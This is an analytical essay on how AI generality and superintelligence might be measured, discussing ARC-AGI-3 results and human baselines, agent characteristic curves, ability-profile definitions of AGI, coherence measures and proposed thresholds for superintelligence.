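With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually uses about as many actions as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra's notes suggest that it saved actions by recording the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and its plans in a compact notation it had made up for the game.

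### Whether the games measured the formula

ARC-AGI-3 measures the experience term of Chollet's formula fairly directly. Each action is a unit of experience, so an agent that learns a game in fewer actions has needed less experience to reach the same skill. The measure is approximate because the count includes the actions that carry out a solution as well as those that discover it. Suppose a level takes 20 actions for someone who already knows it. A person who takes 24 has used 4 to learn it, and an agent that takes 32 has used 12. The agent needed three times as much exploration, but the scoring formula uses the ratio 24/32, or 0.75.

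The designers used a rough substitute for generalisation difficulty that resembles Chollet's definition. They checked whether one program could solve two of their games while being at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. If two 1,000-character solutions could be replaced by a joint program of 1,000 characters, the games were probably too similar. This check compares the games only with each other, whereas the formula requires the distance between a game and everything in a model's training data.

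Nobody measured priors. The design assumes that test-takers bring only core knowledge, which poorly describes a language model that has read about thousands of video games. In the spring, that reading seems to have done as much harm as good, since it led the models to mistake other games for Breakout. Two systems with the same score may also have started with very different prior knowledge, and Chollet's formula would rate them differently.

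The action count also leaves out thinking. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper acknowledges that efficiency could also be measured in time, computation or risk, but uses actions to stand for all of them so that people and machines have a common unit. Astra's run at maximum effort with the adapter cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. The human testers cost about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they solved. People still cost less by this measure, though computing prices change quickly and wages don't measure the resources a brain uses. ARC Prize estimated that the electricity equivalent of the brain's energy would cost less than a tenth of a cent per attempt.

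### Training and harnesses as experience

Under Chollet's definitions, a model's priors include everything it learned before the test, even practice on similar tasks. Models may have had such practice for ARC-AGI-1 and 2. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt gave the colours only as numbers and did not mention ARC, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model, whether by accident or on purpose. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. A "new" puzzle then resembles one the model has practised, so solving it reflects prior training rather than efficient learning.

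For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to make this harder by keeping 110 of the 135 games private and making those more difficult than the public ones and different in kind. This stops a model from memorising particular games, but not from practising on similar ones. A model trained on many invented games that come without instructions might become very good at such games in general. That would be a real skill, but it would inflate the score as a predictor of how fast the model will learn an unfamiliar job.

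A harness is harder to classify because it can contain either strategy for particular games or a method for working out how a game works. Researchers at Duke University built a harness of the first kind after studying three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another game the model scored 0% with or without it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this reached about 99% on the public games without any change to the models. The procedure reran games that scored below 80 with a stronger model and kept the better result, so it did not test first contact with a game in the way that people were tested.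 The harness also instructed the models to behave like a physicist, which in the formula is prior knowledge supplied by the designers.

The Provider Adapter adds memory but no advice about games. Under the Standard harness, a model loses its reasoning after each move, except for what it wrote in its notes. The human testers could remember their earlier thoughts, although they had no notepad. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than on the Standard harness at maximum effort, so memory mattered far more than how long it thought about each move. The adapter's result seems to be better evidence of how efficiently a system learns compared with a person. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it treats all companies alike and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it.

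Memory can even take the place of further training. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system built on an open model that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, running for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. During a game, the agent tries short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The model isn't trained on the test games, so everything the agent learns about them is in those files and in its context. Chollet's "learner" is then the model together with its files, and the experience is what the agent adds to the files as it plays. But one of the selected submissions used weights that reinforcement learning had already improved, so part of its skill at exploring may again have been a prior.

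### The dispute over the human baseline

The foundation describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish all of them. The per-game counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts (42%) on the public games, which are the easier ones. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another and 2 of 12 finished a third.

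A fair criticism of the baseline is that a score of 100% is well above that of the average participant, who would have lost many points on unfinished games. In the baseline's defense, some participants may have lacked motivation. The testers were members of the public in 90-minute sessions, with a small bonus for each game solved, and half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. Some of those people might have succeeded had they persisted, but it's impossible to tell from the data how many.

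The baseline for actions has a related bias. It is the median among people who completed the level, so it excludes those who got stuck. Very few people finish the late levels of the hardest games, and when only two do, the foundation's "upper median" rule sets the baseline at the slower one. Astra's 96% therefore compares it with a middling player among those who finished each level.

The foundation also changed the scoring rule after it previewed the games. The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level, and scores were capped at 100%. The foundation found that a lucky early choice could decide who came second, and that a player who beat the baseline on every level but one still fell short of full marks. Switching to the median player and a higher cap raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so it doesn't explain the rise from below 1%. It does change the meaning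 of a perfect score, which under the original rule required matching the second-best of about ten people on every level.

None of these choices reverses the main finding. If most participants could not finish a game and Astra finished it in half as many actions as the median finisher, Astra learned that game more efficiently than an ordinary person. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", but it does not regard this result as AGI because the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals. Faisal reports that the next version, which the foundation plans to launch in early 2027, will target the invention of new ideas. The definition covers "any skill", and the 135 puzzle games were always a sample from a narrow part of that range, so the foundation's position need not be read as moving the goalposts.

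### Adaptation without a human ceiling

ARC-AGI-3 can't measure much beyond human ability. The foundation revised or dropped any game that people found too hard. Scores are also capped, so an agent that learns a level in a fifth of the usual number of actions scores no higher than one that is 15% better than the baseline.

Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues proposed in 2026, removes this ceiling. They doubt that human abilities are general enough to serve as the standard, and define their target as a system that can learn to surpass people at any important task people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They propose measuring how long a system takes to adapt to a new task, which doesn't require comparing it with humans. For example, if one system learns to design working enzymes to a set standard in two days and another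 takes twenty, the first adapts ten times as fast.

Adaptation time is easier to measure than Chollet's ratio, but it rewards prior knowledge, which his ratio was meant to discount. A system that already knows the task needs no time to adapt and gets the best possible score, whereas his formula would give it zero. Time also depends on hardware, so doubling the number of processors may improve the score without changing how the system learns. Someone also still has to decide which tasks are important. The measure suits a buyer who wants a new skill quickly and doesn't care whether the system learned it or already had it. To find out how well the system learns, a tester would have to fix the hardware and choose tasks for which the system had no preparation.

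Graded families of rules offer one way to control the preparation. The tester starts with a base rule, for example that pressing a key slides a block until it hits a wall, and makes variants that differ from it by one change, two changes and so on. One copy of the agent practises the base rule before it meets a variant, and another copy meets the variant fresh. The difference between them measures transfer:

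share of actions saved = 1 − (actions needed after practice / actions needed without it)

If the fresh copy needs 40 actions on either variant, and the practised copy needs 10 on the near one and 30 on the distant one, practice saved 75% of the actions on the near variant and 25% on the distant one. If the practised copy needs 50 actions, the saving is −25%, and practice has misled it, much as the teleporting theory misled Opus 4.7 on the second level. An agent that only memorised the base rule should lose its savings after the first change or two, while one that understood the underlying mechanism should keep them for longer.

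This comes closer to measuring generalisation difficulty than ARC-AGI-3 does, because the designer knows exactly what has changed. The length of the code that turns the base rule into the variant is an upper bound on the complexity of the variant given the base rule. But the grading still depends on the language the designer writes the rules in, and a one-line change to the code may be a large change for a person. A family of sliding-block rules also covers only a small part of the tasks an agent might meet, so the tester would need many families and a way to combine their results.

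## Combining results on many tasks into a measure of generality

The simplest way to combine results on many tasks is to average them, as universal intelligence, AIQ and the ARC-AGI scores do. But an average cannot show whether a system is general, because a system that gets full marks on half of the tasks and zero on the rest has the same average as one that gets half marks on every task.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, show that even scores across tasks are not a reliable sign of generality. In their example, two agents each get 15 of 24 questions right. The first gets two or three out of four right on each of six tasks. The second gets nearly everything right on four tasks and nothing on the other two. The second agent fails only as the questions get harder, while the first,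 despite its more even scores, fails every question from one subject, including the easy ones.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, also treat a system as general if it succeeds at every kind of task up to some level of difficulty. Their example is a pocket calculator, which counts as general for multiplication even though it fails on numbers too long for it to handle. It would not count as general if it could multiply only even numbers.

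### The agent characteristic curve

Hernández-Orallo's approach therefore starts with a difficulty scale. An agent characteristic curve, ψ(h), gives the agent's average success on tasks of difficulty *h*. Two numbers summarise the curve:

Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve

Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. M is larger when the agent's successes are on harder tasks. If an agent solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing harder, M is Ψ²/2, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Moving any success from an easy task to a hard one leaves the area unchanged but raises M, which lowers generality.

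The table compares three invented agents on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Difficulty | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 2–4 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 4–6 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6–8 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 8–10 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Capability, Ψ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| M | 13 | 25 | 37 |
| Spread, S | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Generality, 1/S | 1 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

All three average 50% on a test with equal numbers of questions in each band. If 60% of the questions came from the two easiest bands and 20% from the two hardest, the averages would be 70%, 50% and 30%, but the curves would not change. High generality also makes an agent predictable. Anyone who knows a task's difficulty can predict whether A will solve it, except in the middle band, while B has a 50% chance of success in every band.

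Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that real agents can have high capability but low generality, or the reverse. They compared 48 people with 12 programs on a test of continuing letter series. Two programs that look for arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of the type they look for and failed easy ones of other types. On a reinforcement learning benchmark, by contrast, simple Q-learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

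### Generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind calling models intelligent: that we want systems that do well at many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that a real property called intelligence produces the results. They consider only the first necessary. An engineer can train a robot to play handball, badminton and polo without supposing that it has some amount of "athletic intelligence". They also report that models with higher ARC-AGI scores do not reliably do better on LMArena, a benchmark of human preferences.

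The weak link with LMArena shows that the two benchmarks measure different things, which a defender of intelligence testing could accept. The proposed replacement is also less new than it sounds. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as the expected score over a distribution of tasks, an average with the same form as universal intelligence except that it does not specify the weights. They then correctly object that an average cannot distinguish an agent that fails only trivial tasks from one that fails only the hardest, and turn to the agent characteristic curve.

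Their formula for spread measures how widely an agent's successes scatter around their own average difficulty. They credit it to the 2021 paper, but that paper's formula is different. By their formula, A and C in the table both have a spread of about 3.6, so an agent that fails every easy task is rated just as general as one that fails every hard task. The 2021 formula avoids this because it measures from the bottom of the scale.

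### Whose difficulty?

The curve replaces the problem of choosing task weights with that of choosing a difficulty scale. Doubling the length of the scale above 6 leaves the tasks in the same order, but the capabilities of A, B and C, which were equal, become 5, 7 and 9. Only a perfect step keeps its spread of zero however the scale is stretched.

Measured generality also depends on how difficulty is defined. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues examined 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species. When difficulty depended on how many similar flowers belonged to another species, the more capable programs tended to be less general (a correlation of −0.32). When it depended on the number of yes-or-no conditions needed to separate a flower from the rest, the correlation was 0.11, and a different program was the most general.

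For language models, one has to decide whether "difficult" means difficult for people or for models. Educational testers often use item response theory, which estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together from a table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a student two units above it has an 88% chance. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) treated language models as the students and fitted this formula to the answers of more than 4,000 models on each of six sets of questions. They then compared the resulting difficulties with human-based measures such as school grade, expert ratings, answer length and number of reasoning steps.

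Most of the correlations were weak. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in a set of mathematics problems. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty in one mathematics set and −0.08 in another. These measures are only proxies for how hard people find a question, and records of how often people answered each question correctly might agree better with model difficulty. Newer models whose results were not used in the estimates also did worse as the estimated difficulty rose.

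Kordi and colleagues also sorted the questions by difficulty into ten equal groups and trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time. The models improved most on neighbouring groups. Training on questions of a very different difficulty sometimes left them worse than no training. Skill at one level of difficulty therefore does not automatically carry over to easier or harder questions, so a tester has to measure performance at every level.

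The same model can therefore have a steep curve on a scale of model difficulty and a nearly flat one on a scale of human difficulty. The first curve is more useful for predicting the model's failures, while the second is better for comparing the model with people because it shows whether the model fails at things people find easy.

### Consistency on easy questions

Even at a single level of difficulty, an average doesn't show whether a model always fails the same questions or occasionally fails any of them. Two models might each get 95% of easy questions right, one because it always fails the same 5% and the other because it has a 5% chance of failing any question. If each has four tries at every question, the first gets all four right on 95% of questions and the second on only 81%. If one success in four is enough, the first still scores 95% and the second nearly 100%.

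Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026) built a benchmark of 544 questions, in groups of four close variants, to expose such lapses. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each group started from a question that was easy to explain, easy for people without special knowledge, and that at least one of five models had failed in four tries.

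The best five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. They scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough. Their errors therefore seem to come mostly from lapses rather than missing abilities. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and the strict score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

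These figures overstate how often models fail at easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that some model had already answered incorrectly. People also make slips, so a strict score below 100% does not by itself show that a model is less reliable than a human. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where additional reasoning helped much less than it did with text. This concentration of errors suggests a real gap in the models' generality, which a single-try average of 97% almost completely hides.

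### Ten human abilities

An ability profile shows where a system is weak, while a difficulty curve shows only that it is uneven. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

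Ten broad abilities each count for 10% of the AGI score. Each is divided into narrower abilities with their own tasks. Within general knowledge, for example, common sense, science, social science, history and culture count for 2% each. The definition specifies what to test but doesn't fix the questions, so anyone can assess a system by hand or with the best tests available at the time.

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
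|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero on memory storage, meaning that they could not retain what they learned from recent experience. A person with GPT-5's mathematical ability who could not form new memories would be considered to have a medical disorder. These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, and current models may have very different profiles.

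The score is capped at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a successor that proved famous conjectures would score no higher in mathematics. The cap suits a definition of human-level AI, as Hendrycks and colleagues intend, but the score cannot measure superintelligence.

"A Definition of AGI" weights its ten abilities equally to reward breadth, but the result still depends on how the abilities are divided. Three of the ten concern memory. If storage and retrieval were a single ability, GPT-5 would score 20% on it, and its average over the resulting nine abilities would be 61% instead of 57%. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence has the same problem because it relies on "domains of interest".

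Each of the ten scores is also an average and can hide unevenness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) splits visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra ranks first outright in 11 of them but is behind Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colours and at locating abstract concepts in an image. The best score by any model was 50.0% for visual reasoning and 45.3% for recognising the content of text. Before the benchmark included Astra, eight models had all failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions in each of three runs.

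### How far strengths can offset weaknesses

In the AGI score, ten extra points for mathematics make up for ten lost points in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that abilities depend on one another, so a total failure in one should limit the whole. The alternative is a generalised mean of the *n* scores *s*, with an exponent *p* that controls how much a strength can offset a weakness:

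M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With *p* at 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest scores. For two abilities, the results are:

| Scores | Average (p = 1) | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
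| 90% and 10% | 50% | 30% | 18% |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Fourati's coherence measure is the average of M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. (Fourati uses an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5 instead of the 57% in the table above.) For GPT-5, M(p) is 50% when *p* is 0.5, 16% when *p* is 0, and nearly 0% when *p* is −0.5 or lower.

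One of GPT-5's ten scores is zero, which would make its geometric mean zero. The reported figure is 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth. With a floor of one thousandth, the geometric mean of the scores in the table would be about 31%. The coherence measure depends less on very small floors, but a floor of one hundredth would raise it to about 36%. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish a score of one millionth from one of one thousandth, so part of the result comes from an arbitrary constant.

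Grouping affects the geometric mean even more than the ordinary average. Merging storage and retrieval removes the zero score and raises GPT-5's geometric mean to 54%. Raising its storage score to 30%, as Fourati simulates, also brings the geometric mean to 54%, but adds only three points to the ordinary average.

As support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% was close to its ARC-AGI-2 scores, which were about 10% and 18% depending on the version. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests have no common scale. For example, GPT-6.2's 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 does not show that its abilities have become almost perfectly balanced.

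It is also doubtful that every weakness should pull down the total. A blind person with full marks on the other nine abilities would have an arithmetic mean of 90% but a geometric mean of 0, or 25% with Fourati's floor. Few people would accept 0 or 25% as a measure of that person's general intelligence. A missing ability matters when a task needs it and nothing else can replace it, which varies from task to task. Fourati's objection does hold for an employer who wants one system to do a whole job, because forgetting every instruction overnight could ruin otherwise excellent work.

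### A profile in place of a total

One can avoid these choices by not adding the scores up. Google DeepMind's earlier scheme, Levels of AGI, classed systems as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to recognise five degrees of breadth instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out DeepMind's newer framework, which gives each system a profile over ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

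For each faculty, testers would give the same private tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, under the same conditions. The system's score is the percentage of the sample it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues distinguish systems that are below the median in at least one faculty, above it in all ten, or at the 99th percentile in all ten.

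If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, so the true share is higher, but a system that passes is still more evenly capable than a typical adult. If the threshold were the 99th percentile in every faculty, perhaps nobody in the sample would meet it.

Burnell and colleagues' framework does not count speed as a faculty, because speed depends partly on hardware, but they want testers to measure it separately. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score. Burnell and colleagues' framework also tests a whole system with its built-in tools, so the intelligence credited to a model depends partly on its harness, as it did in the ARC-AGI-3 results.

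For now the framework is only a plan for measuring generality, and its published profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues judge the existing benchmarks inadequate, with large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are public, so models may have trained on them.

### Do human factors apply to machines?

Both lists of abilities come from research on people. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying factors that explain why some test scores rise and fall together. People's scores on nearly all tests do this, and Charles Spearman called the factor they share *g*. But a factor describes how individuals in a group differ, not how general any one of them is. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 mazes to 496 people, no single factor explained more than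 12.3% of the variation, yet some of those people solved almost every maze up to their own limit of difficulty.

Factors can also change with the group being tested. If three people score 1, 2 and 3 on a test of arithmetic and the same on a test of vision, the correlation is perfect and one factor explains all the variation in scores. Adding three copies of a program that scores 10 at arithmetic and 0 at vision changes the correlation to −0.79. Because a program, unlike a person, can be copied, there is no natural population of machines to analyse. Researchers have nevertheless applied factor analysis to AI systems. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that the resulting factors are hard to interpret and depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks are included.

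GPT-5's scores are evidence against assuming that abilities are related in machines as they are in people. Fourati argues from human psychology that weak memory limits reasoning. But GPT-5 received 70% of the marks for reasoning and none for memory storage, so most of its reasoning did not require the ability to form lasting memories. A high score on one ability is therefore much weaker evidence about the others in a machine than in a person. The list of abilities can still serve as an inventory of what people can do, which is all that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition strictly needs. Burnell and colleagues take this view of their own taxonomy. They expect that some human faculties may not matter for machines and that machines may have some that people lack.

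Zhou and colleagues keep human concepts only where they help to explain machines. They keep reasoning and comprehension but consider "working memory" and "processing speed" not very informative about AI. Their method rates each question on 18 scales for how much it requires abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and knowledge of several fields. A language model assigns the ratings using written rubrics that define the levels. The method then uses a system's results to produce a characteristic curve and an ability estimate for each scale, without reference to any other system.

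If a system has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system should fail because its second ability is too low. A single difficulty score would not show the reason. A separate scale records the volume of work, because ten easy additions marked as one question are harder to get entirely right than one addition but demand no more mathematical ability.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Training a model to reason at length improved its logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, its understanding of other minds. The ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods based on the raw text did, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. This predictive success is a stronger reason to accept a set of abilities than its origin in human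 psychology, because a set that did not fit machines should predict their performance badly. The study has since appeared in *Nature*, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*.

The scales have no upper limit in principle, but the rubrics describe separate levels only up to 4 and group everything from 5 upwards into one category. Two systems that both handle this hardest category could differ greatly without the profile showing it, unless someone writes rubrics for higher levels.

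## Where superintelligence begins relative to humans

Universal intelligence, optimisation power and the various ability scales all rise smoothly, and none has a point at which a machine becomes superintelligent. Researchers can rank systems without such a point, but a forecaster asked when superintelligence will arrive, or a legislator who wants to ban it, needs a threshold.

The theory defines only one point on the scale, the top, which AIXI occupies and no real machine can reach. Nearly everyone therefore sets the threshold for superintelligence relative to humans. "Super" means above human, and it matters in practice whether people can still compete with a system, check its work or stop it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which proposed the measure of adaptation speed described earlier, rejects humans as the reference point. It questions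 how general human intelligence is, which is a good reason not to base a measure on human abilities, but people would still want to know how a machine compares with them.

### Beating the best person

The best-known thresholds are in Levels of AGI, a scheme by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises its upper levels. A system is rated competent if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, expert at the 90th and virtuoso at the 99th. A level 5, or "superhuman", system outperforms all humans. The chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold reach this level in their own fields. A general system at level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence.

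Testers can check the middle levels with a few hundred skilled volunteers, but not level 5, because the best person in a sample is rarely the best in the world. If skill follows a bell curve, the 99th percentile is 2.3 standard deviations above the average, while the best of 1,000 people is typically about 3.2 above it and the best of eight billion about 6.4. Level 5 also doesn't depend on the size of the lead, so a program that narrowly beats the world champion is at the same level as one that never loses. Bostrom's definition, by contrast, requires a large lead.

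The threshold also depends on whether the machine has to beat each person overall or the best person at each task. A machine that scores 80 in each of ten subjects has a far higher total than a specialist who scores 95 in one and 30 in the rest, but in each subject it loses to that subject's specialist. *From AGI to ASI* allows that a system at expert level in everything, but no higher, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, since no person has that breadth. It places such a system between AGI and ASI.

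### Beating a whole research field

The same report sets its own threshold for ASI much higher. In virtually all domains of human activity, the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Against 30,000 experts, it would have to surpass 300,000 person-years of work in about a year.

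The definition compares the machine with a group partly because an AI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and a high threshold avoids having to decide whether these are one mind or many. It limits the experts to 2010 technology because people can do more as their tools and textbooks improve. In the extreme case, they could match an ASI at anything by first building one and then asking it for the answer, which experts with 2010 technology could not do in ten years.

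Fixing the date at 2010 creates problems. Nobody can assemble the experts, so someone has to guess what they would have achieved. Some tasks also depend on later inventions. *From AGI to ASI* mentions a 500,000-line program that was converted from the programming language Zig to Rust in under two weeks. Zig did not exist in 2010, so the experts would need a manual, which isn't allowed under the rule. And as people's tools improve, a machine could be far above the experts of 2010 without being far above the people of its own day.

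The report also considers a "human obsolescence" test, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. Suppose that on some task people alone score 20, the system alone scores 80, and the two together score 90. The system far outperforms people but fails the test because adding them still raises its score. The report rejects the test partly because it may set the bar much higher, especially if people can use AI to amplify their own abilities. It also considers the name misleading, since people would still have to direct an ASI towards results they found worthwhile. One advantage of the test is that it works for easy tasks. A machine that plays perfect tic-tac-toe can't outperform a careful person, but it passes because adding people doesn't improve its play.

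### A margin for each family of tasks

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a threshold that one can calculate from test scores. The name refers to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. The levels run from AAI-0, a fixed script, through AAI-4, full AGI, to AAI-5, superintelligence. Testers divide the tasks into families and give them to the agent and to teams of human experts under the same conditions. For each family:

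margin = (agent's mean score − experts' mean score) / (s / √n)

Here *n* is the number of tasks in the family, and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between the agent's and the experts' scores on each task. The agent covers a family if its margin reaches a published threshold, for which Chojecki suggests 2. Coverage is the share of families the agent covers, and it must be at least 95%.

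The scores below are invented:

| Family | Tasks, n | Agent | Experts | s | Margin | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 100 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Diagnosis | 25 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Negotiation | 16 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | No |
| Simple board games | 25 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.0 | No |

The agent is ahead in all four families, but its coverage is only 50%. Its largest lead is in negotiation, but it fails there because there are few tasks and the results vary widely. With 64 tasks and the same means and spread, the margin would be 3.0. In programming, a lead of 0.001 would be enough if the test had 40,000 tasks. The margin measures how confident one can be that a lead exists, not how big it is, so a threshold for superintelligence would also need a minimum lead.

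The 95% figure has no effect, because the same rule requires the margin to reach the threshold in every family. Chojecki acknowledges this and keeps the figure as a reminder. Requiring every family rather than 95% of them matters when there are many families. If an agent's true margin is 3 in each of 20 families and measurement errors are independent, its measured margin would reach 2 in at least 19 families about 15% of the time, but in all 20 only about 3% of the time.

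AAI-5 has five further conditions, including low cost, self-improvement that is not slowing down in most families, and a steady supply of new tools and revisions that the agent makes itself. A system that far surpassed every expert but could no longer change would fail the last of these, though it would satisfy Bostrom's definition.

Chojecki also proves that an agent at AAI-3, or "baby AGI", will reach AAI-5 in finite time. The proof assumes, among other things, that every margin below the threshold keeps growing at or above some fixed rate. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, and it can't hold for the board games in the table, where the agent already has the maximum score.

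### Tasks with a low ceiling

The problem with the board games can arise with other tasks too. With 25 tasks, even a perfect agent can't reach a margin of 2 unless the experts lose marks on at least four. If the experts are also perfect, the formula divides zero by zero. Yudkowsky's definition avoids the problem by accepting optimal performance in place of superhuman performance, and the coverage rule could include the same exception.

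The exception applies only to tasks with a known ceiling. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2007 that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so a program that never loses cannot do better against a perfect opponent. In the board game Hex, the first player provably wins with perfect play, although nobody has a complete winning strategy for large boards. Nobody has proved the result of perfect play in chess, so a run of draws might mean that both players are perfect or that they share the same weaknesses. When two systems have reached a known ceiling, a tester can still compare how long they take, as *From AGI to ASI* does in its ASI threshold.

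### What "all tasks" can mean

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that people have only some of the abilities a truly general intelligence would have, and that they could not meaningfully take part in some domains. If "general" means able to do all tasks, including those in such domains, then people are not generally intelligent and any AGI is already a superintelligence. Most definitions avoid this conclusion by counting only tasks that people do or care about, which is why *From AGI to ASI* refers to domains of "human interest and activity".

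No machine can be best at every task, because for any computable agent, a task can be designed around its program so that it scores zero. A person who knew nothing about the design could easily beat it at that task.

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, presents a similar impossibility theorem for games. It concerns finite games in which two players see every move and may both gain from cooperating. The players swap roles and play repeatedly, and one outperforms the other if its expected payoff is higher. A superhuman machine must outperform a human in at least one game and never be outperformed in any. Experts must also never judge its strategy to be below average for people. Ismail concludes that no such machine can exist under three assumptions:

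- **Access:** the human can read the machine's program, and so knows its strategy.
- **Rationality:** the human plays whatever earns the most against that strategy.
- **Freedom of the mind:** the machine cannot copy the human's mind or use it to predict the human's choices.

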